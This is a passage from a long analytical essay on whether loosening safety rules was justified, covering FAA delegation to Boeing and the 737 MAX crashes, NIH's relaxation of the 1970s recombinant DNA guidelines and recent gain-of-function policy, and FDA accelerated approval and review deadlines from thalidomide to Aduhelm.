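Boeing's secrecy did the most direct harm to the pilots. The Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening without knowing that MCAS existed. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year.

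The single sensor is harder to blame on secrecy. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess it independently. The FAA and Boeing both failed to class the software as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny. The FAA also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots rank simultaneous warnings, after accepting Boeing's argument that it would be impractical and too expensive. Every other Boeing airliner line has such a system, and it might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

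Weak rules also made secrecy easier. The House Transportation Committee noted that Boeing did not have to tell the FAA or its customers about the 10-second test, and that Boeing's representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent. The strongest evidence against the 2005 programme is that an engineer who was supposed to be acting for the FAA spotted the sensor problem three years before the first crash and raised it only inside Boeing. Under the older system he would have had his own contact at the agency. He might still not have told the FAA, since Boeing would have paid him either way. But in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it.

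Secrecy explains less of the second crash, because the FAA knew about MCAS after the Lion Air accident. It issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond but did not name the software. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. Applegate's memo had also forecast the loss of aircraft, but this time the regulator had the forecast. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency was counting on pilots to react quickly and still did not know about the 10-second test. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

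The House Transportation Committee's staff called the FAA's oversight of Boeing a case of regulatory capture. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Boeing's minutes show that it wanted to avoid certification work, and FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry. But Boeing's concealment suggests that capture is not the full explanation, because Boeing would not have needed to deceive the FAA if the agency would have agreed to anything.

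### The case for delegation

The best argument for delegation is that manufacturers usually know more than the regulator. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, a National Academies panel reviewed how the FAA certified aircraft. It found that the industry's engineers were more technically competent and had more up-to-date knowledge than the FAA's. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

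Flying also became much safer while company engineers did most of the checking. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident involving an American airline's passenger aircraft killed more than one person. Delegation doesn't explain all of the improvement, since cockpit warning systems, pilot training and engine reliability also got better, but a very good safety record is possible under it.

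In *Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process* (2020), an expert panel the transportation secretary appointed after the MAX crashes judged the system effective and recommended keeping delegation. The panel was right that ending it would be a mistake. But its case supports the long-standing use of company engineers better than the newer practice of letting the company manage them. Engineers' knowledge helps the regulator only if it reaches the regulator, and on the MAX it often didn't.

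Delegating to individual engineers therefore seems to have been justified, although it did not catch the fault in the DC-10's door. The 2005 change did harm, although nobody can say how many of the 346 people killed would have lived without it. We cannot tell what effect the 2018 law had, because Congress changed the system again within about two years.

### The 2020 reforms and the return of some work to Boeing

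In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer, and to assign those employees advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfered with the employees' work faced civil penalties. Manufacturers had to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA could not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would react. These measures address what went wrong on the MAX fairly directly, but they still allow the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers.

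The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting after December 2022. Boeing missed this deadline with the last two versions of the MAX and asked for relief. Congress lifted the deadline that month but required Boeing to add two safety features to the whole MAX fleet, including a better check on the sensor readings.

Some problems at Boeing persisted. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that the company's system still left room for managers to retaliate against employees acting for the FAA. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

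The FAA has since handed some work back to Boeing. It had been issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself since 2019, and for each new 787 since 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and from 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The change covers finished aircraft, not the approval of new designs, which is where the MAX went wrong. It is close to a conditional relaxation, because the FAA still inspects some of the aircraft itself and can compare its findings with Boeing's reports.

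## Was it right to relax the early rules on recombinant DNA?

The biologists who first joined genes from different species asked for rules on their own work before anyone had been harmed. Within three years, many of them wanted those rules loosened. Unlike the car, fuel and aircraft makers, they then ran experiments to test for the danger they had feared.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that combines genes from different organisms. Talbot explains the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an official account from 1983. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, cuts up DNA from another species the same way, and mixes the two. Some plasmids close up with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene every time they divide.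 The foreign DNA is usually less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own, but if the cell also reads the gene, it makes the protein it codes for, which is how bacteria can produce human insulin.

The worry began with a plan by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* recounts that colleagues led by Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory objected because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so altered bacteria that escaped might carry cancer genes from person to person. Other scientists worried about bacteria that made toxins or resisted antibiotics. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the researchers were biochemists with less experience of dangerous microbes than microbiologists had.

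### The pause, Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

In February 1975, 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 21 of them were journalists and most of the rest were scientists who did this research or had relevant expertise. After three days, an overwhelming majority agreed by show of hands that most of the work could go ahead if each experiment had suitable containment.

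NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, so some of the later loosening only brought the rules back towards what the scientists had first proposed. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment:

- P1: the practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
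- P2: extra precautions, including safety cabinets for some steps.
- P3: a whole laboratory with air flowing inwards, so that microbes do not drift out.
- P4: airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports.

They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on microbes that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The lowest used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. For the higher levels, researchers weakened K-12 further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Experiments that looked riskier needed more of both kinds of containment.

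NIH banned researchers from cloning genes from the most dangerous microbes or genes for powerful toxins, and from deliberately releasing altered organisms. It also banned them from growing more than 10 litres of bacteria whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product.

The early rules on recombinant DNA were purely precautionary, since all the feared harms were hypothetical. At first they applied only to laboratories funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but no national law extended them to private companies.

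Some towns went further. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a review board studied it. According to Talbot, the board's members included the owner of a heating-oil business, a nurse and a social worker, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH rules with a few additions, and the council agreed.

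### Who wanted looser rules

Most of the early pressure to relax the rules came from academic scientists, whose research they restricted. According to The Scientist, restrictions on cloning cancer genes from viruses lasted until 1979, so Janet Mertz, a Stanford researcher who had made recombinant DNA in 1972, was never able to clone it in *E. coli*. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, to clone the human insulin gene.

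By October 1977 a scientist who had called for the 1974 pause was writing to oppose a bill in the House of Representatives. He argued that three years of experience did not support his original fear, and that the law would slow useful research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, including this one, and some would have extended the NIH guidelines to industry. More than 100 witnesses testified, but members disagreed over the details and no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Further attempts in 1978 failed. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* credits this partly to the success of the guidelines. The bills' failure weakened no existing rule, but it left companies free to decide whether to follow the guidelines.

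The companies cared most about volume. Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, got bacteria to make human insulin in 1978 and licensed the method to Eli Lilly, the main American insulin maker. Supplying a country's diabetics would take batches much larger than 10 litres, and the revised guidelines of 1978 required the NIH director's approval for certain experiments above that size. The law did not oblige companies to seek approval, but several did. NIH's advisory committee studied each request, and NIH then approved large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and two other proteins. In April 1980 NIH recommended containment standards for work on that scale.

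Some critics thought bacterial insulin was not worth any risk. One submission in the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing record, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), argued that slaughterhouses could collect more pig pancreases instead of "running the risk" of *E. coli* making insulin inside people's guts. Pig insulin differs from human insulin by a single amino acid and worked for most patients. The objection was sensible in 1977, but it depended on whether the altered bacteria could live in the gut at all, which scientists could test.

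### Testing the feared risk

In June 1977 experts on gut bacteria and infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Earlier feeding studies had found that K-12 did poorly in the human gut, and researchers had tried and failed to make it cause disease by adding genes from strains that do.

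This evidence was good but narrow. Even if K-12 was harmless, it might pass a plasmid to a hardier gut bacterium, and the consensus did not cover other host organisms. A workshop's consensus is also weaker evidence than an experiment, particularly when many of the participants want to get on with their research.

The experiment that came closest to the original fear used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Polyoma infects mice easily and they make antibodies to it, so a blood test can reveal an infection even in a mouse that looks healthy. That made it a good choice for testing whether bacteria carrying the virus's genes could infect an animal.

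The NIH team first measured how infectious the virus's DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles. Injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was still typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

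In companion experiments published the same year, the team put the polyoma DNA into weakened K-12 in a P4 laboratory, then gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral genome infected none of the mice. But purified recombinant DNA containing two copies joined end to end did infect some mice when injected, though it was far less infectious than the virus itself, which anyone could already study under ordinary precautions.

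Putting a tumour virus into a bacterium had therefore made the virus much less dangerous, the opposite of what people had feared in 1974. But the team had tested only one virus in one kind of host, and had not tested whether a bacterium making a hormone might harm someone it colonised.

### Loosening in stages, 1978 to 1982

NIH loosened the guidelines gradually:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
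| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for those with the lowest apparent hazard; a formal process for later changes |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 allowed at P1; a voluntary scheme for private companies |
| July 1981 | Most K-12 experiments exempt |
| April 1982 | Case-by-case approval in place of the list of banned experiments |

The 1978 revision took about a year and a half. NIH published a first draft in September 1977, held a public meeting, and convened specialists on viruses and plant diseases. It then mailed a 136-page second draft to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses.

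NIH also changed who made the decisions. Its advisory committee had begun with 14 members, all scientists. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. From then on, anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public. By 1982 NIH was amending the guidelines about every three months. That year the advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary for everyone, but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

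This was close to a conditional relaxation, although NIH set no numerical target like the FAA's limits on engine shutdowns. NIH also did things partly in the wrong order. It proposed its formal programme of risk experiments in April 1979, four months after the first big loosening in December 1978, and the polyoma papers also came out in 1979. When it loosened the rules, it was relying mostly on the Falmouth consensus, other expert meetings and several years of uneventful laboratory work.

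NIH also had a conflict of interest, since it paid for the research it was regulating, and the scientists on its committee came from the field that would benefit. This could easily have led to capture, but the committee met in public, and outsiders gained seats as the rules loosened. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture requires policy to move away from the public interest, and nobody has shown that it did.

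### What followed

By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years, and nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. No outbreak or injury from the dangers scientists feared in the 1970s has come to light since.

The benefits came quickly. The Food and Drug Administration approved Lilly's human insulin in October 1982. It was a modest improvement for most patients, as the critics had predicted, but it meant insulin no longer had to come from animal glands. Recombinant growth hormone made a bigger difference. Doctors had been treating children with hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses, and in 1985 it emerged that some of it had given patients Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain infection. Distribution in the United States stopped that spring, and the agency approved Genentech's recombinant version in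 October. A recombinant hepatitis B vaccine followed in 1986, replacing one made from the blood of infected people.

Some of these drugs would probably have been developed even under the 1976 rules. NIH could have granted exceptions for insulin, as it did for the 10-litre limit, and companies were not legally bound by the rules. Genentech had also built its insulin gene from chemicals, which avoided some of the strictest requirements for human DNA. Keeping the rules would mostly have burdened university laboratories, where thousands of routine experiments would have needed costly facilities or been left undone. Nobody can say which discoveries that would have delayed, but the stricter rules would have added almost no safety.

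Relaxing the rules turned out to be right. It was also a sound decision on the evidence available at the time, although NIH would have had a stronger case if it had waited a few months for the polyoma results.

### Could the harm have gone unnoticed?

The absence of reported injuries from recombinant DNA needs some scrutiny, because leaded petrol also seemed harmless for decades. If a million clones had produced no harmful event, the true rate would probably be below about three in a million, but that inference holds only if somebody would have noticed the harm. An epidemic of a new infection would have been hard to miss, but a few extra cancers among laboratory workers could have gone unnoticed.

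One such alarm came in 1986, when the Pasteur Institute in Paris found a cluster of unusual cancers among its staff, several of whom had worked in molecular biology. Investigators never tied the cancers to recombinant DNA, and the staff had also handled chemicals and radioactive materials. Long-term records of laboratory workers would have given a clearer answer. Still, the case for safety rests on experiments as well as the absence of observed harm. Lead accumulates in the body, but experiments in the 1970s gave reason to think that K-12 would die out and that swallowed viral DNA would do nothing.

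Jesse Gelsinger's death is a more serious objection, but it involved a different use of the technology. Gelsinger, who was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder, joined a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Researchers injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later from a massive immune reaction. Federal investigators found that the team had not properly reported earlier side effects.

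The 1978–82 revisions did not cause Gelsinger's death. They loosened controls on bacteria in laboratories, while NIH's committee began reviewing human trials in the 1980s. A later relaxation is more relevant. NIH (1996) proposed cutting the committee from 25 members to 15 and reducing its part in overseeing gene-therapy experiments, and it soon left the approval of individual trials to the Food and Drug Administration. It is uncertain whether the committee would have prevented Gelsinger's death, because it had already reviewed the trial in 1995. His death does show that safety evidence from bacteria in flasks was a poor guide to the risks of injecting engineered viruses into patients.

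### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The fears of 1974 have lasted longest over gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do this to predict how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which set off a long argument over whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident. The argument grew after Covid-19, whose origin remains disputed.

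The K-12 relaxation doesn't settle this argument. NIH's evidence was about a weakened bacterium, and the agency continued to require containment for work on dangerous microbes. The method that worked in the 1970s is also harder to apply here. Researchers then could find out whether a feared experiment was dangerous by doing it in a weakened host, but finding out whether a flu virus can become more contagious may require making the more contagious virus.

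American policy has recently become much stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered a pause on 5 May 2025 in federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the replacement of a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research that was due to take effect the next day. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that officials paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

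The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review borderline projects, and researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Like the 1976 rules, these are tied to federal funding, so controlling privately funded research would take a new law.

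The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into preventing and treating disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of gain-of-function research, thinks the policy's wording is so uncertain that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, Huxiu reports. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

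NIH is also replacing the 1976 guidelines. They were organised around a technique, so they applied to a harmless bacterium with a new gene but not to an unaltered natural pathogen. In August 2026, NIH published a draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), that would cover all research with biological hazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease, and reduce the paperwork for low-risk experiments.

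## Did faster drug approval save more lives than it cost?

Keeping the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA would mostly have delayed research, but strict drug rules can directly cause deaths, because patients may die waiting for a medicine that works. Loosening the rules too far can also kill patients by letting a harmful medicine onto the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has made both mistakes.

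### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The best-known push for a quick approval failed. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey thought Merrell's evidence was thin. Each time she told the company its application was incomplete, the 60 days began again.

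Merrell contacted the agency about her some 50 times and complained to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell for more evidence, including evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company did not have. That November, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

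Some American children were injured too, because Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called trials. The FDA counted 17 cases, and later research suggests there were more.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, so luck played a part in the outcome. Her decision was still good, because she had a specific warning sign and the company could not answer her questions.

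In October 1962 Congress passed a law that ended automatic approval of new drugs and required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. This requirement became the most expensive part of the law, but it would not have blocked thalidomide, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, not counting new versions of old drugs, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Based on how the number of new drugs had followed drug sales before the law, Peltzman estimated that it would otherwise have stayed near 40, and he blamed the law for the gap. He used drug sales to estimate what the missing medicines would have been worth. After subtracting the money patients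 no longer wasted on useless drugs, he put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on every prescription.

Peltzman probably blamed too much of the fall in new drugs on the law. Their number had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in countries that had not changed their rules. He also thought few of the older drugs were useless, but the FDA later reviewed medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third.

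William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, coined the term "drug lag" after finding that British patients got many new medicines years before Americans did. The lag sometimes protected Americans. The FDA never approved practolol, a heart drug that Britain approved in 1970. Within a few years, doctors found that it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining.

### Two changes in 1992

By the late 1980s, people with AIDS had the strongest case against the FDA's pace. Most would die within a few years, so a trial that ran until enough patients had died to show whether a drug worked was no use to those waiting for its result. In October 1988, more than 1,000 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters. Drug companies also wanted faster approval, as did the Council on Competitiveness, a White House body led by Vice President Dan Quayle that took up business complaints about regulation.

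The FDA responded with accelerated approval, set out in a December 1992 rule. A company could win approval for a drug against a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For HIV this was the number of immune cells in the blood, and for cancer it is usually whether tumours shrink. The company then had to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients lived longer or felt better. If the trial failed, the FDA could withdraw the approval. The FDA had loosened its rules on conditions, as the FAA did when it let twin-engined airliners fly further from land in steps.

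The same year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their drugs and the agency promises to decide by a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the Act as a bargain between the FDA, Congress, companies and patient groups. The agency had six months to review an important drug and 12 months to review an ordinary one, which was cut to 10 in 1997. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and if it missed too many, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

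The fee law counts as a relaxation only because it limited how long the FDA could spend reviewing a drug. The standard of proof stayed the same. The law also paid for more reviewers, and the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

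### Life-years gained and lost

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to compare the fee law's benefits and harms in years of life. They used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the dollar value of earlier access to patients, then converted it into life-years. They estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also counted every drug submitted under the first two versions of the law that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to these drugs. They called this an extreme upper bound, because it attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

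The estimate of the harm was probably far too low because it undercounted deaths from one drug, Vioxx. Merck sold this painkiller from May 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, using reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA. Most side effects are never reported to the FDA, which warns against using these reports to work out how often a harm occurs. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and colleagues instead compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on other painkillers. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart problems nationwide. If 44 percent of these were fatal, as Graham's team assumed, between 39,000 and 62,000 people died. At the 16.2 lost years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues estimated, that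 would be at least 630,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the gains.

A senior FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. Graham's estimate does extrapolate from one insurer's patients to the whole country, but even a tenth of it would exceed the "extreme upper bound" for all the withdrawn drugs combined.

To judge the fee law, we need to know how many of those deaths a slower review would have prevented. The FDA approved Vioxx in six months. At the average pace of 1991, the review would have ended in the summer of 2001, after a trial of about 8,000 patients had shown more heart attacks on Vioxx than on an older painkiller. The agency might still have approved the drug, since it responded to that trial by changing the label and leaving Vioxx on sale. Even if it had, the delay would have removed about 27 of the drug's 64 months on the market.

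Using the lower estimate of deaths, the fee law did more harm than good if faster review caused more than 22 to 49 percent of the harm from Vioxx, with the exact threshold depending on which estimate of the law's gains is right. A share in that range is plausible, so it is unclear whether the law did more harm than good.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether the deadlines themselves caused harm. They reported in March 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs just before a deadline, and that these drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning, more often than drugs approved at other times. CTV News listed Vioxx, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol among the near-deadline approvals.

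The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval close to the deadline is weak evidence that a review was rushed.

Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

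| | Near a deadline | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% had serious safety problems | 3% |
| Corrected study | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The corrected gap is about 13 drugs against 11. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but reclassifying a few drugs would change it noticeably.

In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues extended the work to drugs approved up to 2007, and controlled for the disease each drug treated and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times higher and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times higher. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the data still contained errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link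 between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own finding.

The evidence that deadlines cause mistakes is suggestive but weak. Some drugs may reach the deadline because they raise hard questions, and these would have more problems later under any timetable. The studies also don't measure the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, so even if everyone accepted their findings, they couldn't show whether faster approval saved lives overall.

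### HIV drugs

Accelerated approval worked best against HIV. The FDA used early forms of it for two drugs in 1991 and 1992, and in December 1995 it approved saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, a type of drug that stops the virus from maturing. Indinavir followed in March 1996 after a 42-day review. Doctors combined these with older drugs, and American deaths from HIV fell from about 31,000 in 1996 to about 16,500 in 1997. Waiting two or three more years for survival data would have led to many thousands more deaths.

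The indirect signs were not always reliable, even for HIV. The Concorde trial of 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France found that giving the drug AZT before symptoms appeared raised immune cell counts but did not help people live longer over three years. In 1994 some American activists asked the FDA to hold back saquinavir until a large trial had tested it. They feared that quick approvals would leave patients with drugs nobody knew how to use. The amount of virus in the blood turned out to be a better guide than cell counts, and confirmatory trials soon showed that the drug combinations prevented deaths.

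Accelerated approval for HIV drugs is vindicated. The disease was usually fatal, the drugs had large effects, and trials could confirm them quickly.

### Cancer drugs

Cancer drugs later made up most accelerated approvals, and their record is more mixed. The main recent studies count approved uses rather than drugs, because one drug can be approved for several cancers. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers every cancer use given accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (AACR, 2024) reports a Harvard team's study of uses approved from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers uses approved from 2012 to 2020.

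| Study | Uses | Given regular approval | Withdrawn | Shown to help patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | 18% | Longer survival in 33% of those given regular approval |
| AACR | 46 | 63% | 22% | Clinical benefit in 43% |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 57% | 18% | Longer survival in 30% |

The FDA converted some of these approvals to regular ones although the drugs had not been shown to benefit patients, because it often accepted another surrogate endpoint as confirmation. It converted one even though the confirmatory trial had failed. Regular approval removes most of the FDA's leverage, because the agency then finds it harder to make a company finish further trials or to withdraw the drug.

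The percentages understate the benefit somewhat. Naci and colleagues could not tell whether 37 percent of the uses they studied lengthened life, often because the trial had no comparison group or had not run long enough. Patients in a comparison group may also take the new drug once their cancer grows, which hides the drug's effect. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* reports that, for 18 of 23 accelerated approvals, patients in ordinary care lived longer or went longer before their cancer grew. But it also reports gains for three of the four uses that companies had withdrawn, so either its method overstates the benefit or the withdrawals were mistaken.

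Naci and colleagues came closest to answering this section's question. They estimated how many patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, took each drug between its accelerated approval and its regular approval or withdrawal. They then applied survival results from trials, assuming no gain where there were no survival data. About 179,000 patients got early access and gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each.

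Three uses of drugs for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Forty-eight percent of patients took a drug for a use that later trials found did not lengthen life, and 17 percent took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Four uses appear to have shortened lives. Lymphoma drugs cost Medicare an extra $2.8 billion and, on balance, shortened lives.

Early access to cancer drugs therefore added more years of life than it took away, at least among Medicare patients, though the model left out nonfatal side effects. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. For breast cancer, the figure was $4.5 million per year. Patients and taxpayers would have kept nearly all of the benefit if the FDA had backed the few very good drugs and dropped the others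 sooner.

### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for twelve years without proof that it made babies healthier. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because a trial of 463 women had found fewer births before 37 weeks, which the agency took as a sign that babies would be healthier. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of 1,708 women found neither fewer early births nor healthier babies. FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the maker asked for a hearing, which took place in 2022. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

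The confirmatory trial had begun before the approval, but once American women could get the injection from a doctor, few wanted to risk being given a placebo, and the trial had to recruit most of its participants abroad. Approval on weak evidence can make better evidence harder to collect. Leaded petrol created a similar problem by exposing so many children that scientists had almost no unexposed ones to compare them with.

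Approving Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, was a worse decision, though the drug reached far fewer people. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, then found signs of a benefit in one of them. In November 2020, none of the FDA's 11 outside advisers accepted that trial as good evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

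The drug caused brain swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of patients on the high dose, though most of them had no symptoms. It cost $56,000 a year at first, and Medicare refused to pay for it outside clinical trials. Biogen dropped it in January 2024. Congressional investigators found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen, so this is the drug approval that looks most like regulatory capture. Clearing amyloid still had some value as a measure. A similar drug, Leqembi, won accelerated approval on the same basis in January 2023, and a large trial showed that it slowed patients' decline slightly.

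### Overdue trials and the 2022 law

A confirmatory trial protects patients only if the company finishes it. In 2022 the health department's inspector general reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had unfinished trials, and that 35 of the 104 were past their planned completion dates.

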